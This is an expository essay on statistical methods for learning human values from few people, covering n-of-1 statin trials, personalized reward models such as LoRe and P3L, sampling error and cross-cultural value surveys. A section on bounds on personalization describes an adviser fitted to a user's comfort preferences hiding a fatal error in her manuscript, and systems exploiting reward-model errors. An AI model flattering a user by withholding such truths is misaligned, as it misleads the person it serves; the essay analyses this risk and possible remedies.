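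Symptoms averaged 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The participants were right that they felt worse on statins, but they felt nearly as bad on placebo. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect a treatment to harm them. The researchers calculated how much of the increase in symptoms on statins also occurred on placebo:

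(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

They could do this only because the empty bottles let them distinguish symptoms caused by taking a tablet from aches that people had anyway.

Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate this ratio for each participant, because their patient advisers wanted an individual figure. But some participants had about the same symptoms on statins as without tablets, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. For example, someone who scored 10 without tablets, 10.2 on the statin and 15 on placebo would have a ratio of 25. The individual ratios gave a result of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62 to 67. On a statistician's advice, the researchers pooled the scores before dividing. The resulting 90% describes the group, and many individuals may be far from it. One participant had almost no symptoms all year, and another had intense symptoms with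 or without tablets.

Participants discussed their own results with a doctor, and six months after the trial half were taking statins again. SAMSON had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have gone back to statins without the trial.

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports the other series, StatinWISE, which recruited 200 people who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was assigned three two-month periods on the statin and three on placebo, in random order. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each period, when the effects of the previous treatment should have faded. Among the 151 who gave scores on both treatments, symptoms averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin (95% confidence interval 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher), so the statin is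 unlikely to have raised their symptoms by more than a small fraction of a point on average.

Even so, a few of them could have been sensitive to the drug. Of the 113 participants who completed the trial and discussed their results, 17 had averaged at least one point worse on the statin. Those 17 learned that the drug might be contributing to their symptoms, and the other 96 learned that it probably wasn't.

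Both trials give good evidence about people who blame statins for their symptoms, but neither drew a random sample even of those people. SAMSON excluded anyone whose side effects took longer than two weeks to appear, and 86 of the 200 people in StatinWISE did not finish. Both tested the same statin at the same dose.

### Responders who may not exist

The 17 people in StatinWISE may have been sensitive to statins, or may have had more bad weeks on them by chance. The statistician Stephen Senn has long argued that researchers confuse these two possibilities. In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines 1,000 patients who each try a drug once, with success for 700. The result could be explained equally well by a drug that always works for 70% of patients or one that works 70% of the time for every patient, though many people would conclude the first.

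These explanations look the same after one try, but a second would distinguish between them. If the drug always works for the same 70%, 700 patients will succeed twice and 300 will fail twice. If every patient has a 70% chance of success each time, about 490 will succeed twice, 420 once and 90 not at all.

Using a cut-off to decide who has responded makes the problem worse. In Senn's asthma example, one drug improves every patient's breathing by exactly 250 ml more than another, and doctors count 200 ml as a worthwhile improvement. Repeated measurements of the same patient have a standard deviation of 100 ml, so the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or about 141 ml. As a result, 36% of patients will fall below the cut-off and seem not to have responded, although all benefited equally.

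*Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of a drug. Eight responded to the lower dose but not the higher one, which makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait. The most likely explanation is that their condition varied from one occasion to the next.

Senn's solution is to compare the treatments at least twice in each person. Researchers can then separate four sources of variation, which the table applies to a trial of blunt and gentle reviews:

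| Source of variation | In a trial of two styles of review |
|---|---|
| Overall effect of treatment | Users find blunt reviews more useful on average |
| Between people | Some users give higher ratings whatever the style |
| Within people | The same user gives different ratings to the same style on different days |
| Person-by-treatment interaction | Some users consistently gain more from bluntness than others do |

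The interaction is τ² in the two-level model, and it determines whether treating people differently can help. If each user receives only one blunt and one gentle review, the developer can't tell a lasting preference from a passing mood.

The same reasoning applies to StatinWISE. If a person's score varied from one period to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, around 15% of people would average at least a point worse on the statin even if it affected nobody. The researchers found the same share. Counting the people who averaged at least a point better on the statin would give an idea of how often chance alone produces such a gap, since the drug is unlikely to relieve muscle pain.

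In *Mastering variation* (2016), Senn concluded that the common belief that people respond very differently to treatment has no sound statistical basis. He was criticising the evidence for such differences, and some better evidence exists. Schmid and Yang analysed a series of trials in which children with inflammatory bowel disease tried special diets more than once. Certain diets reduced pain on average, but only some of the children benefited. Whether people differ has to be tested for each treatment, and likewise for each kind of preference.

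### What happens when the subject is values

Repeated choices under varied conditions resemble an n-of-1 trial. An adviser could send Ruth blunt and gentle reviews in random order for several months and ask her how useful each one was. At McMaster University in Canada, where Guyatt worked, a trial service gave a definite answer to 88% of its first 57 patients, but it closed after doctors lost interest. Mirza and colleagues blame the time that trials took, and add that in comparisons with ordinary care, the benefits were generally not dramatic. Software could handle the paperwork that discouraged doctors.

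Ruth could tell whether a review was blunt, but a trial could hide from her whether a personalised adviser, one that adapts to the individual it serves, was using her own data. The trial could follow SAMSON's design. In some weeks the adviser would use a profile of Ruth's preferences, in others a stranger's profile, and in others no profile at all. Ruth would know when it was using a profile but not whose. If she rated it almost as highly with the stranger's profile as with her own, most of the benefit would come from her belief that the adviser knew her.

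Such a trial could work for Ruth's taste in reviews if her taste is fairly stable, but many values change through learning, and moral learning doesn't wash out. Suppose Ruth at first rates gentle reviews at 60 and blunt ones at 70, a difference of 10 points. After her first blunt review, she decides that gentle ones are evasive and rates them at 45 from then on. If she receives the reviews in the order gentle, blunt, blunt, gentle, the trial will show that she prefers blunt reviews by 17.5 points. If the order is blunt, gentle, gentle, blunt, the difference will be 25 points.

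Waiting longer between reviews won't help, because Ruth won't forget what she has concluded. Schmid and Yang describe models that allow for a steady trend, or for a person who learns and starts each period from a new baseline. But they warn that lingering effects are hard to estimate from one person who switches only a few times. A developer could instead randomly assign some people to hear a moral argument and others not to, then compare the groups. This avoids lingering effects, but it requires many people and measures only the argument's average effect. It also doesn't settle whether an AI should serve Ruth's original preference or the one she reached by learning.

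Researchers can also study the change itself. In *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Gloster, Nadler and colleagues (2024) point out that a process of change can't be ergodic. They followed 51 psychiatric inpatients through eight weeks of therapy, drew a separate trend line for each patient, and then grouped patients with similar lines. The average trend described individuals poorly, but the groups helped predict patients' well-being at the end of treatment. The groupings are somewhat uncertain because the researchers chose how much weight to give each line's slope partly by looking at the resulting charts. A similar study of moral views could show whether people who reflect for months change in a few common ways or in many different ones.

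Pooling doesn't correct for who takes part, either. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, write that researchers can generalise from single-person studies only if the pattern holds in all, or a large majority, of a representative sample. People who volunteer to rate an adviser for months are unlikely to be representative. If volunteers had a mean of 62 instead of the public's 50, partial pooling would pull everyone's estimate towards 62. A new user's estimate would be 12 points too high on average before they answered anything. This bias would fall to 3.7 points after four answers and 1.2 after sixteen, because the user's own data would count for more. The estimate for the public would stay 12 points too high, as in the pop-up survey.

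## Pooling in AI: reward models shared across users

Partial pooling improved the estimate for Nadia by drawing on everyone else's answers, but the developer had to know beforehand what to measure, in this case a single scale from comfort to blunt truth. A language model's answers differ in many ways, and nobody has a full list of the ones that matter. Personalization researchers therefore use other people's data mainly to learn which qualities of an answer matter, and then estimate how much each user cares about each one.

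### Shared features and personal weights

Write φ(*x*, *a*) for a short list of numbers, called features, that describe answer *a* to prompt *x*. Each user *i* has an equally long list of weights, λ*ᵢ*. The reward is their inner product, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

*rᵢ*(*x*, *a*) = λ*ᵢ* · φ(*x*, *a*)

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) both used models of this form.

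The blunt and gentle reviews from earlier are an example with two features, truth and comfort. Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that the blunt review scores (10, 2) on these features and the gentle one (3, 9), and differ only in how they weight them. Ruth's weights are (0.65, 0.35) and Tom's are (0.4, 0.6). Ruth's rewards are then 7.2 for the blunt review and 5.1 for the gentle one, while Tom's are 5.2 and 6.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ruth would choose the blunt review 89% of the time and Tom would choose the gentle one 80% of the time.

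In practice, researchers learn the features from data instead of naming them in advance. LoRe starts from an existing reward model that represents every answer as 4,096 numbers, and learns a few combinations of those numbers to use as features. It fits these combinations together with all the training users' weights to the recorded choices. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a mostly empty table of users and items by assuming everyone's taste is a mixture of a few common patterns.

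### Fitting a newcomer's weights

For a new user, LoRe keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose Nadia compares pairs like the two reviews above and picks the blunt one three times out of four. If *w* is her weight on truth, the blunt review leads by 14*w* − 7 points. A lead of 1.1 points gives a 75% chance that she picks it, so the best-fitting *w* is about 0.58.

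This can go badly wrong with very little data. If Nadia had made only one comparison and chosen the blunt review, the best fit would be *w* = 1, as though she cared nothing for comfort. Although everyone's data shape the features, only Nadia's own choices determine her weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for fitting each user's weights in isolation and producing a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. Partial pooling of the weights would address both problems.

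Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with two older methods, PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). PAL gives each user an ideal point in a learned space and scores an answer by its distance from that point. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes that all users share. VPL trains a neural network to turn a user's past comparisons into a vector, which a shared reward model takes as an extra input.

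They tested all three on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They trained on 643 participants and then tried to predict the choices of 643 others from about four comparisons each. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | People in the training data | Newcomers |
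|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 |

PAL did almost as well as LoRe for people in its training data, but for newcomers both PAL and VPL did worse than a single reward model with no personalization. Bose and colleagues found that the codes PAL and VPL assigned to newcomers hardly changed as they supplied more comparisons.

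A smaller experiment tests learning from a few people more directly. Bose and colleagues took 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, learned features from 20 of them, and fitted weights for the other 20 using 50 comparisons each. With 150 comparisons from each training worker, LoRe predicted 66.7% of the new workers' choices, against 64.3% for a single reward model. Features learned from 20 people therefore improved predictions for 20 others, but by only 2.4 percentage points, perhaps because the workers wanted similar things from a summary.

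LoRe scored above 93% for simulated new users. But the researchers had created those users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, so the users' preferences fitted LoRe's formula by design.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on how far a model's error on its training raters can differ from its error on raters in general. As with the error about the public mean, only more raters can reduce part of this bound, no matter how many comparisons each rater supplies. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater. But a developer who wants to fit individual weights still needs several comparisons from each person.

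### Which features a group can reveal

Adding raters helps only if they care about different things. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how different they need to be. In each round of Kang's model, a random user from a finite group brings a random prompt. The system offers two or more answers and the user picks one, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two answers. The system then refits the shared features and each user's weights to all the choices so far. It is greedy, meaning it acts on its current estimates and never deliberately experiments.

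Kang measures success by regret, which is the gap in each round between the user's true score for the best available answer and their true score for the answer the system ranks first. According to the main theorem, if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. Otherwise, for any learner in a broad class, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore describes diversity as necessary and sufficient for the best possible learning rate. For data collected in advance, that rate means each tenfold cut in expected regret takes the same number of extra comparisons.

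To define diversity, Kang compares the true features with rival features that could be mistaken for them. Let *g* be the difference between the two for some answer. The difference shows up in people's choices only through

the average over users of (λ*ᵢ* · *g*)²

Kang considers rivals with nearly the correct weights that would still lead the system to give some users noticeably worse answers. The users are diverse enough if this quantity, also averaged over prompts and answers, stays above some fixed positive number for all such rivals.

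For example, three users might have weights on truth and comfort of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0), so none of them cares about comfort. Weights in this model need not add up to 1, and larger ones mean more consistent choices. When one answer is a point more truthful than another, these users pick it 73%, 88% and 62% of the time. If the rival features overstate an answer's comfort by 5 points, *g* is (0, 5) and the average is zero, so no number of choices by these three would reveal the mistake. Adding a fourth user with weights (0, 1) raises the average to 25/4 = 6.25, and her choices reveal the comfort direction.

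Kang proves that a group is diverse enough whenever its members' weights span every direction, so that any change in the features matters to at least one of them. But the three users who care only about truth also count as diverse enough. The condition for diversity ignores errors that never lead to a worse answer for anyone in the group, and a mistake about comfort doesn't make any answer worse for these three.

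Under Kang's other assumptions, the diversity condition always holds. If an error changes which answer is best for someone, it must change that person's scores, and so the choices the model predicts. Kang also assumes that everyone's best answer leads the next best by a minimum margin, and that the set of possible models is compact, which rules out a series of harmful errors that become harder and harder to detect. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that every harmful error then worsens the predictions by at least a fixed amount, and another of the paper's theorems shows that this is equivalent to the diversity condition. The claim that diversity is necessary is therefore true, but no case that meets the assumptions lacks diversity. The remaining result is a guarantee that a greedy system will eventually learn to serve the users it learns from.

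That guarantee doesn't cover newcomers, because the theorem assumes that the system serves the same finite set of users it learns from. If Nadia has weights (0, 1) and joins after the system has learned its features from the three truth-lovers, no choice of weights on those features will represent her preferences. Asking her more questions won't help unless the system also relearns the features.

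The weights of *k* people span at most *k* directions. However long a developer studies Ruth, her choices reveal only the one combination of truth and comfort that she uses. But if truth and comfort were the only things that mattered, Ruth's and Tom's weights together would be enough to produce any other combination. The rewards of a newcomer with weights (0.5, 0.5) would equal 0.4 times Ruth's plus 0.6 times Tom's. For the blunt review, this gives 0.4 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 5.2 = 6.0, which is correct. Two people could then stand in for everyone as a source of features, but each newcomer would still have to supply the weights.

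How much the two people differ also matters. To represent someone who cares only about comfort, the developer would need to take 2.6 times Tom's reward and subtract 1.6 times Ruth's, which magnifies any independent errors in the two reward estimates about threefold. Two people with more extreme and opposite priorities would make a better pair. If values have fifty independent directions instead of two, a dozen annotators must miss at least 38 of them, unless the developer can get features from a source other than the annotators' choices.

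### Predicting choices and giving better answers

Personalized reward models have not reliably produced better answers. According to Kang, Rezk and colleagues found in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) that methods without personalization often match or beat personalized ones, both at predicting people's preferences and in the quality of the resulting behaviour. They concluded that researchers are optimizing measures that do not predict how a system will perform in use.

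Kang offers the theorem as a step towards explaining such conflicting results, but its condition always holds, so it can't explain why some methods fail. The amount of data is a more likely reason. In Kang's simulation, ten users with ten features interacted with the system for 400,000 rounds. In the run that settled fastest, the system made its last mistake after about 103,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 choices per user, compared with about four from each newcomer in PRISM.

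Predicting people's choices is also easier than choosing what to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model matters only through the behaviour it produces, and that it has to score answers unlike any that people have compared. Suppose an adviser drafts 100 equally good answers, and its reward model scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The adviser will pick the answer with the highest score, which will typically be about 2.5 points too high. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to fit reward models to individuals, notes that systems are more likely to exploit such errors when the reward is based on one user's limited feedback.

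Researchers also have trouble measuring whether personalized answers are better. Bose and colleagues explain that the people in an old dataset are no longer available to rate new answers, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Such judges usually learn from a single reward model for everyone and favour what most people like. Their ratings could therefore understate how much personalization helps people with unusual preferences.

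Current reward models often fail even at predicting individuals' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this ability in three domains, and the best model tested stayed below 76% accuracy in each. Larger models were not always more accurate. In one model family, the version with 7 billion parameters beat the version with 20 billion in all three domains.

### Describing a person in words

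Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *P-GenRM* that existing personalized reward models reduce varied, situation-dependent preferences to a small fixed set of principles. A written description is more flexible than a fixed set of features. It can record that Ruth wants the truth about her business plan but not about her late father's poems, even if no one has created a feature for poems.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a language model to turn some of a person's ratings into a short profile of the values behind them. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. Showing the second model the original ratings instead improved its predictions over those of a model given no information about the person, and the profiles provided more than 70% of that improvement on all four large datasets. The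 profiles were also more useful than demographic information on every dataset that had it, except a survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

People can read and correct their own profiles, unlike a list of weights. The method still pools information across people, because the second model learns from other raters how to turn a profile into predictions, and both models have learned from many people's writing. Sorensen and colleagues found that it also worked for people whose ratings were not used in training.

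Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters under shared profiles, which gives a rough idea of how many kinds of people a developer needs to learn about. On the political survey and on judgements about toxic chatbot conversations, two profiles kept 51% and 60% of the useful information, respectively, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. Grouping kept much less on a hate-speech dataset and on a large collection of moral judgements. A few well-chosen people might therefore reveal most of the disagreement on some questions, but probably not on moral ones. The researchers caution that their method may have failed to find the right groups.

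### Learning from an anonymous crowd

All of these methods need a record of which choices came from the same person, which many datasets lack. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, present P3L, a method that can work without one. They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks. P3L represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected behaviour from the chosen one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. When a new user answers some questions, P3L gives more weight to the directions that better predict the answers.

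The crowd's preferences have limited influence on these directions, because reversing a choice only changes the sign of the difference, which still lies along the same line. The choices affect the directions only by shifting the average difference. If the crowd is evenly divided, the directions are about the same as if people had chosen at random. P3L mostly learns how the behaviours differ from one another, so it doesn't distinguish a divided crowd from an indifferent one.

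P3L learns its features largely from the behaviours themselves, which can help with newcomers. If recorded answers differ in comfort, P3L could find a comfort direction even when nobody in the crowd cares about comfort. The limit of *k* directions for *k* people applies to features learned from those people's choices. Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on users whose goals were absent from the training data. The anonymous version predicted 94% of choices correctly in a robot-arm task and 78% in a driving task, while VPL predicted about 42% correctly in both.

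Those predictions did not always lead to good behaviour. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted the robot to do one particular task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle:

| Method | Choices predicted, 2 tasks | Robot succeeded, 2 tasks | Choices predicted, 4 tasks | Robot succeeded, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 50% | 27% | 55% | 0% |
| VPL | 50% | 36% | 52% | 10% |
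| P3L, anonymous | 90% | 33% | 72% | 5% |
| P3L, with identities | 100% | 83% | 78% | 66% |

With two tasks, the anonymous version predicted 90% of choices, but its robot succeeded slightly less often than VPL's, even though VPL's predictions were no better than guessing. Rezk and colleagues worry about this kind of gap between prediction and behaviour. Knowing who made each choice improved behaviour far more than it improved prediction. Each simulated user had a single goal, whereas real people want several things at once, so P3L still needs testing on real people and on language models.

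### Bounds on personalization

Critics of personalization worry that an AI fitted to each user will flatter people. Suppose Nadia makes all her comparisons during a week of rejection letters and chooses comfort every time. LoRe's best-fitting weight on truth would be zero. Later she submits a manuscript with a fatal error. One possible answer explains the error kindly and scores 10 on truth and 6 on comfort. Another avoids mentioning it and scores 2 on truth and 8 on comfort. Because only comfort counts, the evasive answer scores higher, 8 to 6. *One Adapts to Any* warns more generally that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit to those judgements and amplify extreme preferences.

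One remedy it suggests is regularization, which penalises a personal reward function for moving too far from acceptable limits. If regularization pulled Nadia's weights halfway back to an even split, they would become (0.25, 0.75), and the honest answer would score higher, 7.0 to 6.5. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers can also avoid over-personalization by assigning each user to one of a few shared profiles, which also reduces how much private information they store about anyone. Either measure will serve some people with truly unusual values less well, just as partial pooling gives less accurate estimates for them.

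Personalization can also neglect everyone except the user. Suppose Ruth asks the adviser to write her comments on Tom's manuscript. The formula uses only Ruth's weights, so the adviser writes the blunt version, even though Tom will read it and would prefer the gentle one. *One Adapts to Any* proposes combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. A filter is stricter than a penalty, which a user's strong preference for a harmful answer can outweigh. The filter could stop the adviser from writing abuse, but probably not harsh comments on a manuscript, since those are hardly unsafe.

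To take Tom into account, the developer would need a rule for combining his preferences with Ruth's. Adding their rewards would favour the blunt comments by 12.4 to 11.7, while letting the recipient decide would favour the gentle ones. So even an AI that fits each user perfectly has to settle conflicts between people, as a single reward model does. Developers must also train the safety model on somebody's judgements of what is harmful, and those judgements will limit what every user can get.

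## How much values differ between people, and what that costs a small sample

A safety model trained on a few people's judgements suits everyone only if other people would judge similarly. A developer needs to measure how much people differ before calculating how far a small group's judgements are likely to be from the population's.

The calculation uses the two-level model from n-of-1 trials, with its lasting differences between people (variance τ², or 225 for bluntness) and passing differences within each person (variance σ², or 400). If a developer picks *N* people at random, asks each of them *n* times and averages all the answers, the error is the mean of *N* lasting differences plus the mean of *N* × *n* passing ones. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, and the variances of independent errors add up. This gives the formula used earlier for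 the typical error, or standard error:

√(τ²/*N* + σ²/(*N* × *n*))

A developer who can afford 300 answers on the truth-or-comfort scale might spend them in any of these ways:

| People (*N*) | Answers from each (*n*) | Variance from lasting differences | Variance from passing differences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 225 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
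| 300 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The passing differences contribute the same 1.3 in every row because their contribution depends only on the total number of answers. With one person, the error can't fall below 15 points, no matter how long that person is watched. With *N* people, this floor is τ/√*N*, or 8.7 points for three. Getting the error down to 3 points takes at least 25 people, however many answers each one gives.

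Data from one person also can't show how far she is from everyone else. Her 300 answers would vary with a standard deviation of 20, so their average would look accurate to about 1.2 points even if it were much further than that from the population's average.

If people's long-run averages had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 15, it would hardly matter whether a developer collected 300 answers from one person or one answer from each of 300 people. The first sample would typically miss the public's average by 2.3 points and the second by 1.2, a difference too small for most developers to recruit another 299 people.

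Recruiting someone new usually costs more than asking a current participant another question. If finding and briefing a new participant costs as much as *R* answers, a fixed budget gives the most accurate estimate when each person answers about √*R* × σ/τ questions. With *R* = 9, the figures for bluntness give four questions per person. If τ, the standard deviation between people, is only 2, the number rises to thirty.

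### What one person's yes is worth

Many questions about values have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an adviser should mention a flaw nobody asked about. Let *p* be the share of the public who would say yes. A developer who knows nothing about *p* might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. Now one randomly chosen person says yes. Since that was more likely to happen if *p* is high, Bayes' rule shifts the probability towards high values, in proportion to *p* itself. The chance that the next person also says yes becomes

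∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next person says yes, after *k* yeses from *n* people, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 75% after two yeses out of two, and 80% after three out of three.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes used this formula in 1989 to defend people who infer what others want from what they want themselves. In a 1977 experiment, researchers asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "Repent!". Students who agreed estimated, on average, that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 29%. Psychologists named this the false consensus effect and treated it as an egocentric mistake.

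In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) compares the students to two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Each student's own decision is one draw from the population of students. The person who draws a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the share of blue chips than the person who draws a red one. If one draw should change nobody's estimate, then neither should a second or a third, and people would learn nothing from 100,000 draws. Under the uniform prior, the two people would estimate 2/3 and 1/3, which are 33 points apart, as were the Stanford students' estimates.

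People can sometimes predict others' answers from their own. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered questions from a personality test. Guesses that matched the guesser's own answer were quite accurate, while the others were no better than chance. But this method depends on the guesser being typical of the group. In another study, MBA students tried to predict the answers to a consumer survey, and their own answers ran opposite to the consumers'. An AI researcher who infers users' wishes from his own may be in the same position.

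People also give their own choices too much weight when estimating what others would choose. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, described the sign experiment to 222 students and asked how many people they thought had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have worn it gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who wouldn't. The students then learned that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. By the formula, a student's own choice should then have changed the estimate by only about 4 points (22/23 against 21/23), but the gap stayed about the same. In another experiment, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements. Warning them about the bias and showing them the correct figure after each estimate didn't remove it.

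The figure of 2/3 also depends on the prior. If yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers, the chance that a second person agrees with the first is

1/2 + 2*V*

where *V* is the variance of *p* across the questions a developer might ask. With a uniform prior, *V* is 1/12. If every question split the public 90 to 10, one way or the other, a second person would agree with the first 82% of the time. If every question split it 55 to 45, the figure would be 50.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. One person's answer is therefore good evidence on questions where people mostly agree and nearly worthless where they don't, and the answer itself doesn't tell the developer which kind of question it was.

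### What a unanimous group proves

Suppose everyone in a small random sample says yes. With a uniform prior, the developer can be 95% sure that the share of the public who would say yes is at least

0.05^(1/(*n* + 1))

| People asked, all of whom agree | Chance that the next person agrees | 95% lower bound on the public's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% |
| 20 | 95% | 87% |
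| 58 | 98% | 95% |
| 298 | 99.7% | 99% |

If five people agree, most of the public very likely does too. But even if twenty agree, 13% of the public could still disagree, which would be 13 million people in a service with 100 million users. If one of the twenty had dissented, the lower bound on public agreement would drop from 87% to 79%.

The table's lower bound for one person comes mostly from the prior. The calculation used earlier for twelve participants needs no prior, and it gives a lower bound of only 5% when the sample is one person who says yes. When twenty people all say yes, it gives 86%, almost the same as the table's figure.

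So far each person has simply said yes or no, but a researcher may need many choices to find out whether someone has a preference at all. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing each participant separately and then counting how many show the effect. Each test has a known false-positive rate, usually 5%. If a share γ of the population would truly test positive, the expected share of positive results is

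γ + 0.05 × (1 − γ)

and the researcher can work backwards from the count to γ. In one of their simulations, 50 people had effects that averaged zero across the population, and each completed 500 trials. Thirty-two tested positive. Solving the equation gives an estimate of 62%, with a 96% interval from 47% to 76%. A test of the average effect found nothing, because the positive and negative effects cancelled out. The same could happen with an adviser if some people want more comfort after a bad night and others want less.

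The method lets researchers draw conclusions about a population from a small sample, though not from a single participant. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, calculate that 4 positive results out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 and 22 out of 50 all support the same lower bound of 25% on prevalence. The best estimate, however, is about 79% for 4 out of 5 and 41% for 22 out of 50. Results from five people can therefore show that a preference isn't rare, but not precisely how common it is.

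According to Ince and colleagues, adding participants helps less above about 50, while the estimate depends heavily on the number of trials per person. With few trials, many people who have a weak preference will test negative. Extra trials mainly help the researcher detect each person's preference. They don't make the participants more typical, so this result alone doesn't justify studying fewer people for longer.

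### How much people differ around the world

The best worldwide data cover economic preferences. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. They drew a representative sample in each country, usually of about 1,000 people. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and people's readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. They chose the questions by running experiments with real stakes and keeping the survey items that best predicted what people did in them.

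Countries differed substantially. Many of the most patient populations were in Europe or the English-speaking world, and willingness to take risks was especially common in Africa and the Middle East. But people differed even more within countries than between them. Age, gender and cognitive ability explained some of these differences, though not always in the same way. For example, how patience varied with age seemed to depend on how developed a country was.

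Annotators from one country can't stand in for the world, even if most of the variety in values is found within each country. Suppose that 10% of the variance in single answers about bluntness lies between countries. The variance of single answers is 225 + 400 = 625, so countries account for 62.5. A thousand people from one randomly chosen country would then typically miss the world's average by about √62.5, or 7.9 points, while a thousand people drawn from the whole world would miss by 0.8. Adding more people from the same country wouldn't bring the typical error below 7.9 points, just as collecting more answers from one person can't remove the error that comes from relying on that person.

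Surveys that interview people only once also make national differences look less important than they are. Noise such as a passing mood adds to the variation within a country but almost disappears from an average over a thousand people. The variation within countries therefore overstates how much people's settled preferences differ. In the example, countries account for 10% of the variance in single answers but 62.5/225, or 28%, of the lasting differences between people.

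Surveys of broader values find more agreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three international surveys, each with more than 40,000 respondents. One sampled students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two used representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. Respondents agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Only conformity seemed to be shared within cultures but to differ between them. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

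This fits the evolutionary case for a shared human nature, and a few people might be enough to learn values like these from. A developer could learn from almost anyone that people want some control over their own lives, and would rarely be wrong to assume the same of others.

### Agreeing on values but not on trade-offs

An AI needs to know what to do when honesty and comfort conflict more often than it needs to know whether honesty matters, and agreement about each value separately is a poor guide to how people would settle the conflict. Suppose people rate the importance of honesty and of comfort on a scale from 0 to 10. Both ratings average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. About 99.9% of people will rate honesty above the midpoint, and the same is true of comfort. But if everyone favours whichever value they rate higher, the public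 will split evenly when the two conflict. A developer could therefore learn from almost any one person that both values matter, but that person's choice between them would predict someone else's no better than a coin toss.

In a 2021 experiment by McManus and others, participants thought better, on average, of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a cousin. But when the helper had to choose between the two, they thought worse of the one who chose the stranger. The researchers presented these results as a description of how people judge. When McManus and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2023, they found that only about 30% of participants had shown both patterns.

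That figure is low largely because it counts only participants who showed both patterns. About 51% showed the first and 55% the second, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would show both. The published claim was still the best single guess about a new person, because the next most common combination fitted only about 13% of participants. But a developer who built that claim into an AI as the human view of family and strangers would misdescribe about 70% of the people in the study.

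McManus and colleagues then reanalysed nine other papers on moral and social judgement. Across all ten, the published patterns fitted between 3% and 50% of participants, mostly 20% to 40%. They were looking for examples of the problem, so these figures don't show how common it is in psychology generally. The 3% came from a claim that four kinds of relationship fall in a strict order, which is a hard pattern to match. Readers seem to expect published patterns to fit many more people. In a survey of 588 members of the public and 244 researchers, between 73% and 88% of each group took a claim about what "people" judged to describe more than half of the participants.

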